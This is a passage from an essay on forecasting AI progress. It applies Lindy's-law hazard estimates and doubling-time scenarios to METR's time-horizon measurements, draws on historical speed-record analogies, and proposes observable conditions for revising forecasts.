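There is another ambiguity in the rule. Alexander says that a process will continue "on average" for about as long as it already has, but he also calls this length the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) works out the first version, in which expected remaining life is proportional to age. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a trend lasts at least *x* years, and let *k* be the constant of proportionality. Then

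*P*(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−(1 + 1/*k*)).

If the average remaining life equals the current age, *k* is 1 and *P*(*x*) falls as 1/*x*². The chance of a break within three years is then 1 − (2.6/5.6)², or 78%. Alexander's 22% comes from the median version, in which *P*(*x*) falls as 1/*x* and the average remaining life is infinite.

#### If a second break has already occurred

METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up since October 2025 may reflect another slope break. Counting it changes both calculations.

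| Basis for the estimate | One break, in 2024 | Second break, in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of breaks in seven years | 41% | 59% |
| Time since the last change, as a median | 54% | 72% |

The second column is less certain, because the speed-up concerns one company and public scores across the industry have changed less. A forecaster who considers the two columns equally likely would put the probability of a break at about 50% using the first method and 63% using the second. The methods agree only roughly, but both make it hard to defend a three-year forecast that gives a break only a small probability.

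### How quickly the range widens

A hazard estimate affects the forecast only after the forecaster decides which slopes could follow a break. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow with doubling times of seven, four and three months.

| Time ahead | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months | Fastest divided by slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 2.2 |
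| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 16 times | 4.9 |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | 256 times | 24 |
| 3 years | 35 times | 512 times | 4,096 times | 116 |

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between any two of these forecasts grows in proportion to time. In hours, it grows exponentially.

Suppose a forecaster gives the current four-month doubling time a probability of 60% and each of the other two 20%. Her median forecast for two years ahead is 64-fold growth, the same as if she had ignored the possibility of a break, but her 80% range runs from 11-fold to 256-fold. The average is 92-fold, because the fast case raises it far more than the slow case lowers it. She should say whether she is reporting the median or the average.

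METR measured a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. From there, the three doubling times give horizons of about 130, 770 and 3,070 hours by February 2028, or roughly three weeks, four and a half months and a year and a half of work at 40 hours a week.

This example exaggerates the range by applying the new slopes from the first day. If the break comes after one year, the two-year outcomes are 26-fold and 128-fold growth instead of 11-fold and 256-fold. But the example also understates the range by leaving out doubling times shorter than three months or longer than seven. It also assumes that speeding up and slowing down are equally likely, since neither hazard calculation predicts the direction of the next break.

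### Watching the driver

Until 1919, ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aircraft had been improving since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, so their progress did not affect the record. John Alcock and Arthur Brown then made the first nonstop flight, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. A forecaster could have seen signs of this jump in the increasing range of aircraft, but not in the earlier crossing times.

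Grace describes a similar threshold for ballistic missiles, which travel without power for most of their flight. They need a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted a large jump in the speed of delivering weapons once rockets had enough range. But Grace makes this argument in hindsight, and a forecaster at the time would also have had to know to watch rockets.

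For AI, a forecaster can write down what she will observe, by what date, and how the result will change her forecast. The example conditions below are based on figures from earlier sections.

| Quantity to watch | Current trend or level | Observation to name in advance | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | On course for 10²⁸ FLOP around May 2027 | No credible estimate above 10²⁸ FLOP by mid-2028 | Slower growth in compute |
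| Gain in research effort per ECI point | About 9% on average | At least 15% for two leading models in a row | Higher chance of self-sustaining acceleration |
| Length of research task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time | About 16 minutes in October 2026 | More than an hour by October 2027 | More confidence that benchmark gains carry over to real work |

A good condition separates the competing forecasts. The 16-minute figure is a rough calculation, but in a year it will reach about 25 minutes if it doubles every 19 months, or 128 minutes if it doubles every four months. A result clearly below an hour would therefore favour the slower rate, and one clearly above an hour would favour the faster rate. The result would also test Naam's argument that the gap between forecasts and real-world performance is growing every month.

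The next few time horizon measurements are less informative because their uncertainty is larger than the difference a forecaster would be looking for. After one year, a doubling time of four months predicts a time horizon about 2.4 times as long as a doubling time of seven months does, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. Changes in a driver can appear long before the trend departs from its forecast. Annual population growth peaked about 30 years before the total population fell below von Foerster's predicted curve.

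Outsiders can't see some of the most important drivers. According to Infobae, METR found no evidence in Anthropic's internal data of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles from the public report.

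Capability is also becoming harder to track, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November update. In one of the new tests, AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A forecaster should therefore keep separate records for tasks that need judgment. Otherwise progress in programming could hide a lack of progress in choosing research directions, a skill that may matter more for automated research.

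Stating expectations in advance makes surprises easier to recognize. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.3 to 3, starts where his ends. The two ranges don't measure exactly the same thing, but the comparison gives Greenblatt a reason to revise his forecast. A forecaster who had predicted only "some acceleration" could claim to have been right.

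Too many conditions would bring back false alarms, so a forecaster should choose a few and require a second observation before making a large revision.

### The straight line as a default

Predictions that a trend will soon flatten have a poor record in the examples Alexander collects. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to stop accelerating, but both trends continued. His leading example is the S-curve Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data shortly before a new model greatly exceeded it. All exponential growth must end, but that is no reason to expect it to end at the time someone analyses it.

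These examples are all premature predictions of a slowdown, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* made the opposite mistake, since the trend in training compute slowed around the time it was published. Even so, Alexander makes a good argument that someone who expects AI progress to stop before a particular level should either explain what will stop it or say why a default forecast based on how long the trend has already lasted doesn't apply.

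He also prefers a model of the process to any such default. Aircraft speed records, for example, rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. An engineer could have calculated the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have judged that no government would pay for the next one. Such knowledge is a much better guide than the trend's age, but forecasters have only some of it for AI. They understand data centres better than they understand why scaling laws hold.

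The straight line is therefore a reasonable central forecast if no specific evidence favours a bend, but it also needs a range. According to Ge and colleagues, METR's original exponential explained 98% of the variation in the horizons of record-setting models, but that fit doesn't tell us how likely the slope is to last. Alexander's own rule gives a 43% chance that the slope will change within two years if it last changed in April 2024.

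A forecaster who accepts the weights in the example above could predict 64-fold growth over two years, with an 80% range of 11-fold to 256-fold. A company choosing products might plan around the central estimate. A regulator preparing for dangerous capabilities has more reason to plan for the upper end, as engineers do when they test a very large dam against a flood they don't expect to see.
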